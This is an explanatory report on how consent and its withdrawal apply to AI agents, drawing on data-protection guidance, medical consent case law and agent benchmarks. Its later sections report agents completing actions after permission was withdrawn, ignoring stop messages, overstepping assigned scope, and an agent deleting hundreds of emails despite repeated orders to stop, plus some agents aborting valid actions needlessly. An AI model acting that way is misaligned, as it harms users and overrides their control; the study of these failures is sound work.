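### What regulators advise for agents

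The AEPD distinguishes the memory an agent uses for its work from the logs that record what it did. Personal data can end up in both, so a company must be able to find and erase it in both. The authority suggests dividing memory by activity, by case and by user. If Maya's agent kept her letters in a compartment for the second opinion, it wouldn't automatically retrieve them when the insurer wrote. The AEPD also recommends setting fixed retention periods, removing outdated entries and deleting credentials the agent no longer needs. It points out that switching off storage is different from telling an agent to disregard what it has stored, which leaves the data in place.

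Logs let a company reconstruct who received Tom's result, but they also create another copy of it, and a language model that serves several activities may accumulate data from all of them. The suggested remedy is to record only the source and type of each request in the model's own log, and to keep the contents in a separate log for each activity.

To manage consent, a company also needs to trace data throughout its life cycle. The AEPD would have the company record each item's source, when it was extracted, who changed or used it, for what purpose and on what legal basis. With this record, the company could at 10:30 trace Tom's data from his message to the file, the notes, the subagent's brief and clinic A. The AEPD also suggests letting people consent separately to different kinds of data, processing and recipients, and change their consent while the agent is working. Tom could then block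 clinic B without withdrawing his consent for clinic A.

It also recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data. This checkpoint would stop the subagent at 10:31. But Maya would probably be the one approving the message, and she may not know that Tom has withdrawn his consent. She could easily click yes unless the request showed her its current state.

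Requiring approval for deletion also creates a problem because Article 17 requires erasure without undue delay. If Tom withdraws consent while Maya is asleep, the agent shouldn't keep using his result until she wakes up. It can immediately block all use of the result and leave only the deletion for someone to approve. The company needs another employee who can approve the deletion if Maya doesn't answer.

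These are recommendations. The Spanish authority calls its document an introductory study and the ICO describes its report as early thoughts, but both stress that an agent's design affects whether people can use their rights. The ICO's signs of a poorly built system include connections to databases that a task doesn't need and a lack of measures to stop the agent or control further sharing. Without such measures, the company would struggle to comply with Tom's withdrawal at 10:31 even if it read his message immediately.

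### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and allow some use of sensitive data for training AI models, with new safeguards. Negotiations between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that disagreements within the largest party group have paused the Parliament's talks.

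The UK has its own version of the GDPR, so a company that serves users in both the UK and the EU has to follow both versions. The ICO is also revising its guidance on automated decisions to reflect a new British statute, the Data (Use and Access) Act.

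## What do doctors and medical researchers do when someone changes their mind midway?

Doctors have dealt with people changing their minds partway through a task for much longer than software companies have. A patient may ask for a procedure to stop, or a surgeon may find something unexpected while the patient is unconscious. In both situations, courts have had to decide what the patient's consent covered.

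### A test that stopped and started again

The leading Canadian case is *Ciarlariello v. Schacter*, which Bélanger-Hardy (1993) recounts in *Le consentement aux actes médicaux et le droit à l'autodétermination*. In December 1980, Giovanna Ciarlariello went to the emergency department of Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto with a violent headache. Doctors diagnosed bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, a weak and swollen stretch of artery. Between 40 and 50% of people with this condition die within weeks. Before they could operate, the doctors had to find the aneurysm with an angiogram. For this test, a doctor threads a thin tube, called a catheter, from the groin up to the arteries above the heart and injects a dye that shows the blood vessels on an X-ray.

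Dr Keller, the radiologist, explained the risks, including paralysis and death, and Ciarlariello signed a consent form. But she was drowsy from sedatives and spoke mainly Italian, so Keller destroyed the form and sent her back to Mount Sinai so the doctors there could consult her family. After interpreting another explanation for her, her daughter Vera signed on her behalf. The test went smoothly but didn't show clearly whether there was an aneurysm, so the doctors planned a second one for 29 December.

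This time, while a colleague of Keller's was examining the third artery, Ciarlariello began to moan and cry out. She breathed so fast that her fingers went rigid. When she caught her breath, she told the doctors that was enough and to stop the test. They stopped and pulled the catheter partway out. Her right hand was numb, and for a few minutes she couldn't move it. About ten minutes later, Keller told her that only one artery remained and that it would take five minutes. Ciarlariello told her to go ahead. Keller injected the dye, and an extremely rare reaction to it left Ciarlariello almost completely paralysed.

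She and her family sued, and the trial judge found for the doctors. She died before the appeal. The Ontario Court of Appeal also sided with the doctors, reasoning that finishing the test had become a matter of medical judgment. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the family's further appeal in 1993, but it called that reasoning a serious error because it would have returned the decision to the doctors.

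### The court's rules on stopping and resuming

Justice Cory, writing for a unanimous court, held that if a patient withdraws consent during a procedure, "the doctors must halt the process" (quoted in McGivern and Ivolgina, 2013, *Legal Liability in Informed Consent Cases*). Whether a patient has withdrawn consent is a question of fact. He accepted that it can be hard to tell whether a sedated patient is capable of withdrawing consent, and left this to be decided on the evidence, including expert medical evidence. Bélanger-Hardy concludes that, in practice, a doctor with any doubt should stop.

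The court allowed one exception, which lets doctors carry on if the medical evidence shows that stopping would threaten the patient's life or cause immediate and serious problems for her health. Bélanger-Hardy reads this narrowly. A surgeon may use it to close an open wound or take out a catheter, because abandoning the patient in that state would be unacceptable, but not to finish the operation.

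The doctors need new informed consent to resume. They don't have to repeat everything they said the first time, but they must answer the patient's concerns about continuing and tell her about anything important that has changed, such as the risks, the need for the procedure, or circumstances that might affect whether she thinks it is worth continuing. In Ciarlariello's case, doctors had explained the risks six times, and the expert evidence was that her attack had created no new ones. Keller therefore had nothing to add, and her go-ahead was valid.

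Bélanger-Hardy is less comfortable with that go-ahead than the court was. Ciarlariello gave it on an examination table with a catheter still inside her, surrounded by medical staff, ten minutes after an attack of extreme anxiety. Keller had asked for permission to continue, which is subtly different from offering a choice between continuing and stopping. Bélanger-Hardy suggests it would have been better for the doctors to leave the room for a few minutes while Vera or a social worker talked to Ciarlariello. This seems right, and Keller's own caution supports it, since a week earlier she had refused to rely on a signature from a patient who was calm but drowsy.

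The court also thought that a reasonable person in Ciarlariello's position would have continued even after hearing all the risks again. It relied partly on evidence that patients with her symptoms don't refuse angiograms. But as Bélanger-Hardy points out, that evidence concerned people deciding before a first test. Someone who has just stopped a test halfway through may well decide differently. The same caution applies to any system that predicts consent from what most people choose at the start.

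### Consent to an operation on one ear

In *Mohr v. Williams*, which the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided in 1905, the patient never had the chance to object. She had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon examined her left ear properly for the first time and found it in a worse state than the right. Her family doctor, who was in the room, agreed. The surgeon skilfully operated on the left ear instead. She sued him for assault and battery, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50.

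The court compared the patient's consent to a contract that authorised the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". His good intentions were no defence, although they and any benefit to the patient could reduce the damages. The trial judge had found the award excessive, and the higher court upheld his order for a new trial.

The surgeon also argued that the family doctor had consented for the patient by raising no objection. But she had asked him to come because she was nervous about the anaesthetic, and nothing showed he had authority to approve a different operation. An agent could make the same mistake by copying Tom into an email about clinic B and taking his silence as agreement.

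The surgeon's other defence was that the left ear was an emergency. The court accepted that a doctor may treat an unconscious accident victim as far as is reasonably necessary to save life or limb. A surgeon may also treat an unexpected condition found during an authorised operation if leaving it would endanger the patient's life or health. But this surgeon had found the disease in a separate examination, and the patient had never had trouble with that ear. The jury could conclude there was time to wake her and ask.

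Under the Canadian Medical Protective Association's *Consent: A guide for Canadian physicians*, a surgeon may go beyond the agreed procedure if it would otherwise be ineffective or if there is a significant risk to the patient's health or life, but never just for convenience. If the additional procedure is wholly different and can safely be delayed, the surgeon should wait until the patient regains consciousness and then ask.

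A broadly worded consent form doesn't help much either. McGivern and Ivolgina describe *Mohsina v. Ornstein* (2012), in which a woman agreed to the removal of her right ovary and signed a form that also covered "immediately necessary" measures. During the operation she bled near both fallopian tubes, and the surgeon stitched them. Worried that the stitches on the left side might cause a dangerous pregnancy later, the surgeon clipped the tubes, which made her infertile. There was plenty of time to ask her before any future pregnancy, and the court held that clipping the tubes was battery despite the form.

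In *Husain v. Daly*, from the same year, the patient had accepted that the surgeon might have to remove her womb if she bled too heavily. That emergency never happened, but he removed it to treat a different condition he found during the operation. People often give agents conditional permissions like hers, such as "pay the deposit if the clinic won't hold the slot without one", and an agent that remembers only "pay the deposit" has lost the condition.

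An emergency doesn't override a refusal that the doctor knows about. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor gave blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing transfusions. The Ontario Court of Appeal held him liable for battery, with damages of $20,000.

### Asking again before treatment

Courts judge a doctor's conduct after something has gone wrong, while the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, tries to prevent such cases through guidance. Its *Decision making and consent*, which took effect in November 2020, treats consent as part of a continuing conversation. If treatment doesn't start as soon as the patient agrees, the doctor should review the decision immediately before it starts. If treatment is ongoing, the doctor should arrange regular reviews. Doctors should also tell patients that they can change their minds at any time.

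The GMC lists six situations in which a review is particularly important. Most have a close counterpart in the half hour between Maya's instructions and the message to clinic B.

| When a doctor should take particular care to review | A similar situation for Maya's agent |
|---|---|
| A colleague had the original discussion | A subagent is acting on a brief from the main agent |
| Significant time has passed | The agent got permission hours or days ago |
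| The patient's condition has changed | Maya's symptoms have gone |
| The patient may have changed their mind | Tom has sent a new message |
| Some aspect of the treatment has changed | Clinic B wants the complete file, not a summary |
| New information has come out about benefits or risks | Clinic B has had a data breach |

Doctors can sometimes check that a patient still agrees without repeating the full consent discussion. *Individualised consent for endoscopy* (Burr, Penman and colleagues, 2023) gives advice on examinations in which a doctor looks inside the body with a camera on a flexible tube. Patients need to receive information about the procedure and have a chance to discuss it in advance. On the day, somebody who understands the procedure confirms that they still agree, in a private place outside the treatment room. The patient can confirm or withdraw at any later point. The separate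 room matters because it is harder to say no when everything is ready, which also troubled Bélanger-Hardy.

Each stage of a treatment may be acceptable even when the whole course is not. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal clarifies duty to obtain informed consent in multi-step treatment* reports on a Mr Denman, who was left paralysed on one side by complications. The Ontario court held that his doctors had to obtain informed consent to the whole course of elective procedures. It found that a reasonable person in his position would have refused the combined procedure if its risks had been properly explained.

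### When a sedated or distressed patient asks to stop

Patients often ask to stop a procedure when they are least able to explain themselves. *Withdrawing consent*, a Medical Protection guide, advises doctors to stop as soon as it is safe, then explain what will happen if the procedure goes no further, without pressing the patient to continue. The same applies to patients who lack the capacity to make decisions, if they show that they want to stop because of pain or discomfort.

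In the guide's example, Mr D is having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, to find the cause of bleeding. He finds it extremely uncomfortable and insists that the surgeon stop, just as a suspicious patch comes into view. The surgeon stops and tells him about the patch. Mr D then agrees to more sedation, and the surgeon continues and takes a sample. The patch was a good reason to talk to Mr D, but not to keep going while he objected.

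*Is the Transverse Colon Overlooked?*, a study at three university hospitals, found that doctors stopped 41 of 1,447 colonoscopies (2.8%) because of patient discomfort. The figure doesn't distinguish between cases where the patient asked to stop and cases where the doctor decided to.

Patients can withdraw consent most easily where a mistake would do the most harm. In Canada, some patients who have arranged a medically assisted death may waive the final confirmation of consent in case they lose capacity first. According to the Canadian Medical Protective Association, the waiver becomes invalid if the patient then refuses or resists by words, sounds or gestures. Someone who could no longer give valid consent can therefore still stop the procedure, so Sun's asymmetry between giving and revoking consent is already routine medical practice.

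### Data that researchers have already collected

People in medical research can leave at any time without penalty. Stopping an operation ends what the surgeon does to the patient, but when someone leaves a study, the researchers still have the data they already collected. Rules differ on what happens to that data.

Under 2008 guidance on data retention from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs may go on sale, a trial's database must keep all data collected before a participant withdrew. If a drug makes some people ill and those people are the most likely to drop out, removing their records would make the drug look safer than it is and put future patients at risk. The guidance also distinguishes leaving the treatment from leaving the study. A participant may stop taking the drug but agree to further check-ups, which require new consent if the original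 form didn't cover them. Without that consent, researchers may not consult the person's medical records for the study, though they may use public records, such as those showing whether the person is still alive.

Federal rules for other research on human subjects are more flexible. The US Office for Human Research Protections explained in 2010 that researchers may keep and analyse the data they have already collected, but in studies the FDA does not regulate, they may also agree to destroy it if the participant asks.

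UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from about half a million volunteers, lets the participant choose. Its *Ethics and Governance Framework* (2007) set out three levels of withdrawal:

| Level | Contacts the participant | Collects new data from health records | Gives researchers the existing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | No | Yes | Yes |
| No further access | No | No | Yes |
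| No further use | No | No | No |

Even at the strictest level of withdrawal, UK Biobank can't remove a person's data from analyses that researchers have already finished. It destroys the samples it can trace and keeps a minimal record for audit. The levels are useful because people leave for different reasons. Someone who is tired of questionnaires may still want researchers to use their existing data, which a single "withdraw" button would discard.

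Under the US health-privacy rule (45 CFR 164.508(b)(5)), a person may revoke a written authorisation at any time, except to the extent that the hospital or other covered organisation has "taken action in reliance" on it. The revocation must be in writing and, according to the US health department, takes effect only when the organisation receives it. For research, the department interprets the exception as allowing continued use of data already obtained where this is needed to protect the integrity of the study, such as to account for the person's departure or report a harmful side effect. The exception doesn't allow a hospital to send the researchers anything new.

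This rule covers healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so it wouldn't normally apply to Maya's agent, but the distinction fits her case. The agent relied on Tom's consent when it sent the file to clinic A, and his later withdrawal doesn't make that wrong. By 10:31 it has also prepared a file for clinic B. On the department's interpretation, it can't rely on his earlier consent to send that file, because sending it is a new disclosure, however much work went into preparing it. The FDA's statistical reason doesn't apply here, because removing one brother's result from a request for a second opinion doesn't distort a trial. The doctor should still know that the file is incomplete.

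### Dynamic consent

Biobanks and long-running studies face Maya's problem on a larger scale, since they ask for consent once and use the data for decades. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye et al., 2015) proposes replacing the consent form with an online account where participants can see which studies use their data, receive requests for new ones, and change their choices at any time. When a study shares data or samples, it also sends the participants' preferences, so the receiving laboratory knows what limits apply.

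The CHRIS study, which follows the health of people in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni et al., 2022) reports that few participants changed their initial choices, but that they valued being able to. The low rate of change could mean that the first choices were good ones, or that most people never thought about the settings again. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group with ordinary consent forms. Still, it suggests that an agent can't learn much about what people currently want from a settings page alone.

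### What an agent can borrow from medicine

Medicine's most useful idea for agents is a safe stopping point, a state in which the work can end or pause without leaving the person worse off. When Ciarlariello told her doctors to stop, they pulled the catheter back to a position where they could either finish the test or take the catheter out. Surgeons know these points before they start, and designers can plan them for agents too.

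Suppose Maya asks the agent to move a check-up to another day. If it cancels the old appointment first and she then writes "stop", she has no appointment. The agent could reasonably restore the old one without asking, just as a surgeon who is told to stop still closes the wound, but the interruption would not entitle it to book the new one. It would be better to reserve the new appointment before cancelling the old one. This problem doesn't arise at 10:31, because not sending the file harms nobody.

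The rule that consent must be renewed after a material change applies to AI agents almost unchanged. If Maya tells the agent to pause and clinic B then mentions that it shares patient files with a research partner, the agent should tell her so before it resumes. It needn't repeat what she already knows. It should also offer stopping as a real option, since asking "only one clinic left, shall I finish?" would gently pressure her, as Keller's question did Ciarlariello.

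Graded withdrawal would help Tom. "I've changed my mind" could mean that he wants no more clinics to see his result, that he wants the agent to delete its copies, or that he also wants clinic A to stop using it. The agent can ask him which he means, as long as it blocks every use of the result while it waits. The GDPR may require it to erase the result in any case, so it can't take his silence to mean the mildest level.

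The comparison is weaker in other respects. Ciarlariello was in the room, could feel what was happening, and could alert the doctors by crying out. Tom can't see the agent preparing the file, and his message goes to an inbox that the subagent may never read. He is more like a patient under anaesthetic. With such patients, doctors rely on narrow limits on what they may do and on waking the patient to ask, though an agent can usually ask far more easily.

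Medical procedures also involve few decisions, so a doctor can review consent immediately before each treatment without tiring the patient. Ciarlariello's second angiogram had one artery left when she stopped it. An agent may take hundreds of steps in an hour, some of them at the same time, so its designers have to decide which steps need a consent review.

Finally, a doctor is personally accountable for ignoring a patient. The Canadian Medical Protective Association advises that the physician who carries out a treatment remains responsible for obtaining informed consent, even after asking a trainee to explain the treatment. The surgeon in *Mohr v. Williams* had to defend his decision before a jury. A subagent has no licence to lose and can't pay damages, so if it sends Tom's result at 10:31, the company that runs the service or perhaps Maya would face the claim, though neither chose to send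 it at that moment.

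## Do current AI agents notice when a permission has ended?

Ciarlariello's doctors heard her tell them to stop, but an agent learns that permission has been withdrawn only if something puts that into the text its model reads. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks in which a permission ended partway through. When a clear notice arrived in time, the three strongest models almost always stopped. Without such a notice, all five usually finished the task even though they no longer had permission.

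### With a notice and without one

The main experiment used 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to an online service. The agent's instructions allowed the change only while the approval, and the circumstances under which someone had given it, still held. After the agent had prepared the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. Each task was run separately with two such alterations, so each model faced 36 cases in each of three conditions. In the first condition, the agent got no signal of the alteration. In the second, it got a factual notice along with the result of its preparation. In the third, it could look up the current status with a tool. The table shows how often each model completed the task by making a change it no longer had permission to make.

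| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Looked up the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

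Fable's figures cover fewer runs because Anthropic's API refused many of its requests under a cybersecurity rule. The refusals clustered in certain tasks, so the remaining runs may not be typical.

The no-signal column makes the models look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 cases nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. The other 14 are a better test, because the agent's ordinary reading tools would have shown the change if it had looked again. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without authority in 8 of them, Sonnet 5.5 in 9 and Gemma in 13. Maya's subagent would be in a similar position at 10:31 if it could open the inbox that holds Tom's message but its plan didn't include checking it.

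Sonnet 5.5 never completed a task without authority after receiving notice that its permission had ended. But when it had to check the permission's status itself, it did so in only a third of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol checked in nearly all of them. Designers therefore can't assume that an agent will use a status tool if given one.

In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in the notice condition, the notice came too late because the agent had sent the preparation and the final change together. Larger models also combine steps. In a separate test with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, all five models requested two changes to the same record in one message. The first change altered the record, so the approval for the second no longer applied, but the framework carried out both.

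Agents can also stop too readily. In another test, the software alerted the model when a record that an action relied on had become invalid, and the model had to commit or abort the action without checking further. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4 of 215 invalid actions and Sonnet 5.5 committed none. But GPT also aborted all 54 valid actions, on the grounds that they needed checking again, and Sonnet aborted 32. Qwen committed nearly all actions, valid or not. An agent can therefore have a low rate of unauthorised actions because it rarely acts, and such an agent would be little use to Maya.

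A more useful measure is whether an agent finds a permitted way to continue. In a version of the main experiment where the service refused unauthorised changes, each model faced 42 cases with a legitimate way forward, such as rereading an updated record. GPT-5.6 Sol took it in 30 cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 16. Fable took it in 29, which was every case its provider allowed it to answer.

### Reading a stop message and carrying on

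Older models could notice an order to stop and still finish the task. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents the harmless job of checking a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then writing a summary. After the first or second command, a message told the agent to issue no more commands and report what it had done. Half the time the message appeared at the end of a command's output, and half the time in the conversation itself.

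OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. When the message was in the command output, they never mentioned it in their final reports. When it was in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 reports, but only after running the rest of the commands. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same set-up, so the failure wasn't universal even among models of that period.

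The same agents were better at not starting a task than at stopping one partway through. When a server's login message asked automated programs to stay out, most of the models withdrew in 55% to 100% of the runs in which they received it. A halt message arrives when the task is already half finished, so finishing it may look like the helpful thing to do.

These results seem to contradict Santos-Grueiro's, where a notice stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in all but one run. The newer models probably account for part of the difference, but the instructions may matter too. Santos-Grueiro's agents knew from the start that they could act only while the approval held, so a plain statement that it had ended was enough. Munirathinam's agents had only the message to rely on. An agent also has some reason to distrust orders in a command's output, since they might come from anyone who can write there. If Maya's agent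 begins with the rule "use Tom's result only while he agrees", Tom later needs only to state that he no longer agrees, rather than give the agent an order.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, interruptions by the user, in *When Users Change Their Mind*. They tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and planning routes. About 60% of the way through, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or dropped a detail. The researchers call dropping a detail "retraction", but the user is asking for less and doesn't withdraw any permission.

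When a requirement was added, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the updated goal in about 55% of tasks and Mistral Large 3 in about 23%. These figures don't measure how often the agents missed the message. An agent could also have failed because the website was difficult, and the comparison runs don't rule this out, since they never received the complete request.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to a university, then says the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The unsuccessful agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong route. Maya's agent could make the same mistake by telling Tom that it won't share his result while leaving it in the file waiting for clinic B. An agent's acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that a withdrawal has taken effect, because the pending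 work also has to change.

### Why success scores hide the problem

Developers usually judge agents by whether they complete tasks. One common test, tau-bench, has an agent serve a simulated shop customer, then compares the shop's database with the correct final state. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission that the account holder could withdraw.

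When the withdrawal came just before the first change to the database, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma made the change anyway in all 12 of their runs, and the official scorer gave every run full credit. When the agents looked up the status and learned of the withdrawal, those four models never made the change, and the scorer gave them no credit. The scorer works as its designers intended, since the original tasks contain no withdrawals. But a developer who chose or trained a model on this score alone would be rewarding it for ignoring withdrawals.

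Software tests have the same blind spot. Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix two old bugs in Requests, a widely used programming library, and publish the result. The instructions gave a command for checking whether the approval to publish to production, the live version, was still valid. If it wasn't, the agent was to publish to staging, a separate trial environment with its own approval. After the agent had read the production approval, the owner withdrew it without telling the agent.

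In one version, the publishing service didn't check approvals. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published to production without authority in all 12 runs, and their code passed every test. In another version, the service checked approvals and refused. None of these agents had looked up the approval's status before trying to publish. After the refusal, they published to staging instead in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other, so they could follow the rule once they knew it applied. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their results provide little evidence about withdrawal.

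A test can avoid this blind spot by recording separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it was authorized to do what it did. In Maya's case, getting a second opinion from clinic B would pass the first measure and fail the second.

### Overstepping when nobody has withdrawn anything

The insurer's request at 10:40 is a different problem, because Maya's permission is still in force but doesn't cover what the insurer asks for. Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents go beyond what their principal assigned. Each task lists the instruction, what counts as completion and the actions that would exceed the assignment. In their opening example, Emily asks only for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete. Her agent archives and deletes some itself, which exceeds the assignment even though nothing important is lost.

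The researchers did 6,864 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three agent frameworks. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Agents that finished the task overstepped about as often as those that didn't, and agents did not overstep less in configurations with higher completion rates.

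Single runs understate the risk to someone who regularly delegates the same job. When the researchers repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, about 24% of agent-task pairs produced at least one overstep.

In matched tasks, ordinary pressures such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient procedure led agents to overstep in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious instructions planted in the agent's materials. One of the ordinary pressures is an expired instruction that still seems to apply, which closely resembles a stale permission, but the study gives no separate rate for it.

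As an earlier section explained, agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped less often. That finding is less reassuring because, in 68% of the runs where an agent both overstepped and contacted the principal, the agent asked nothing until after its first overstep. Telling Maya about a disclosure afterward may help her limit the damage, but it doesn't let her decide whether to allow it.

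*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The paper defines drift as an agent exceeding its permitted data, tools, scope or time while pursuing the user's goal, without any outside instruction to do so. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox to add detail. Each of the paper's 648 tasks offers a permitted route and a tempting shortcut.

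Of the 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in 57% of runs and the Qwen models in 43% to 61%. The most common form of drift was taking too much data. In about 15% of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 continued beyond the intended period, which resembles relying on an expired permission.

These rates are so high partly because of how the tasks were chosen. The automatic filter accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, and people reviewed those that kept failing. Cao and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often drift happens in ordinary use. At least one run finished cleanly on 86% of the tasks, so the shortcuts were usually avoidable. But a human reviewer who checked 20 tasks found the permitted route fully workable in only 14.

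In this benchmark, the more capable models drifted more, partly because the weakest ones did too little of the work to exceed their permission. One Llama model drifted in only 3% of runs but completed 27% of them. The strongest models completed between 90% and 93%, but their drift rates differed by 17 percentage points. Together with the AuthorizationBench results, this suggests that once a model can do the work, its skill is a weak predictor of whether it will stay within its permission.

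A more elaborate framework didn't solve the problem either. Making one Qwen model plan the whole task before acting cut its drift from 61% to 8%, but the success rate among runs that stayed within bounds fell from 94% to 23%.

### Approvals in released products

The software around a model can also apply an approval too broadly or keep it too long. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws that the makers have since fixed) for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval hadn't covered. For instance, one product showed the user a command without some of its details and then ran the complete version.

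In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. OpenClaw, for example, ran a script under an old approval after someone had rewritten the script. It also carried out an action even though the owner had tightened the policy while the action was queued. A fault in Jenkins, an older tool for automating software builds, is the closest to Tom's case because it let a script run again after someone had revoked the script's approval.

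The advisories show that such failures occur in real products, but not how often. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, possibly because it had more flaws or because its developers published more of them.

Products can also reuse approvals by design. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how eight coding agents store a user's approval. Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode can turn an approval into a rule that allows later actions without asking. The study also replayed ordinary programming tasks to see how quickly these rules accumulate. The last column of the table below covers only actions that would have needed approval at the start.

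| Agent | What a later action must share with the approved one | Later actions allowed without asking, after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The same tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The same command name | 84% |
| Codex | The same opening words of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after a single task. If Maya's agent stored approvals this way, then once she approved one email to clinic A, it could also email the insurer without asking her.

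Codex applies its stored rules in later sessions and in other projects, while OpenCode limits them to the project where the user approved them. Of the other four agents, OpenHands keeps an approval only for the current conversation, Cline and Continue use general settings, and Aider's stored rules only block actions. Most of the versions date from August or September 2026, and updates may have changed these details.

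Exact matching makes a rule narrower but doesn't tie it to the reason for the approval. Codex's rule, for example, records part of the command but not the task or the user's reason for allowing it, so nothing in the rule shows that its purpose ended with the task. Retained approvals also increase the harm that hostile content can do.

### What newer models and real use might change

None of these studies covers the newest models. The interruption tests used some of the oldest models studied, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, so their results are the most likely to be out of date. Models could also quickly get better at checking a permission's status. GPT-5.6 Sol already checked in nearly every run of the main experiment that offered a status tool, though in the coding tasks where the publishing service refused, it had tried to publish without checking. Developers could presumably train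 models to check more consistently.

Even a better model couldn't detect a change that nothing it reads reveals. Sometimes the model has no chance to check at all. In another of Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, the agent requested a change, a person approved it, and the framework carried it out without giving the model another step. The record had changed in the meantime, and all 28 changes went through without authority. Preventing this requires a check outside the model at the moment of action.

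The tests may also make withdrawal easier to handle than it is in practice. Santos-Grueiro's agents had the rule in their instructions and received clear notices, whereas Maya might just type "hold on". The tasks were also short. The main experiment allowed at most 16 requests to the model, and AuthorizationBench had a five-minute limit. Over several hours, an agent has more chances to lose a notice when its software shortens the working record.

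In other ways the tests are harsher than ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro timed the withdrawals to fall between an agent's preparation and its action, when they are easiest to miss, and most permissions probably don't end then. So Maya can't use the figures to estimate how often her agent would act on a permission that has ended.

Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable because the tasks stay the same. In 20 pairs of runs where GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved identically up to the change, a notice reduced unauthorised completions from 17 to none. This is good evidence that telling an agent about a withdrawal works, at least when its instructions already explain what a withdrawal means.

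No study reports separately on Tom's situation, in which a third party tells one agent that he has changed his mind while another agent is about to act. Cao and colleagues left subagents out of their benchmark. One of Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks involved delegation, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate the effect of delegation.

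## How do agents' memories lose or alter what people agreed to?

When software shortens an agent's working record during a long task, a limit can disappear from it although nobody has withdrawn or changed it.

Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had asked OpenClaw to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted hundreds of emails. She told it to stop twice, in different words, then ran to the computer it was working on and shut it down, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Her post about it drew nearly 10 million views (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking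 about 'accountability laundering'*).

She saw this happen herself. Her explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost her instruction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the compaction explanation to her and doesn't confirm it separately.

Compaction is a plausible cause, but not a full explanation. Yue sent her orders to stop while the agent was already deleting, so an earlier summary can't have dropped them. She had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and said she didn't yet know whether she had missed one. The agent later admitted breaking her rule, but a language model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it.

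### Why a summary drops limits

In compaction, a model, often the one doing the task, replaces the older record with a summary of the goal, the progress so far and the next step.

At 10:25, a summary for Maya's agent might read: "Arranging a second opinion for Maya. File with hospital letters and brother's genetic result is ready. Sent to clinic A. Next: clinic B." The summary is accurate, and the agent could easily continue from it, but it omits that Maya allowed her letters to be used only for the second opinion. When the insurer politely asks for the letters at 10:40, the agent has them, and its record contains no reason to withhold them.

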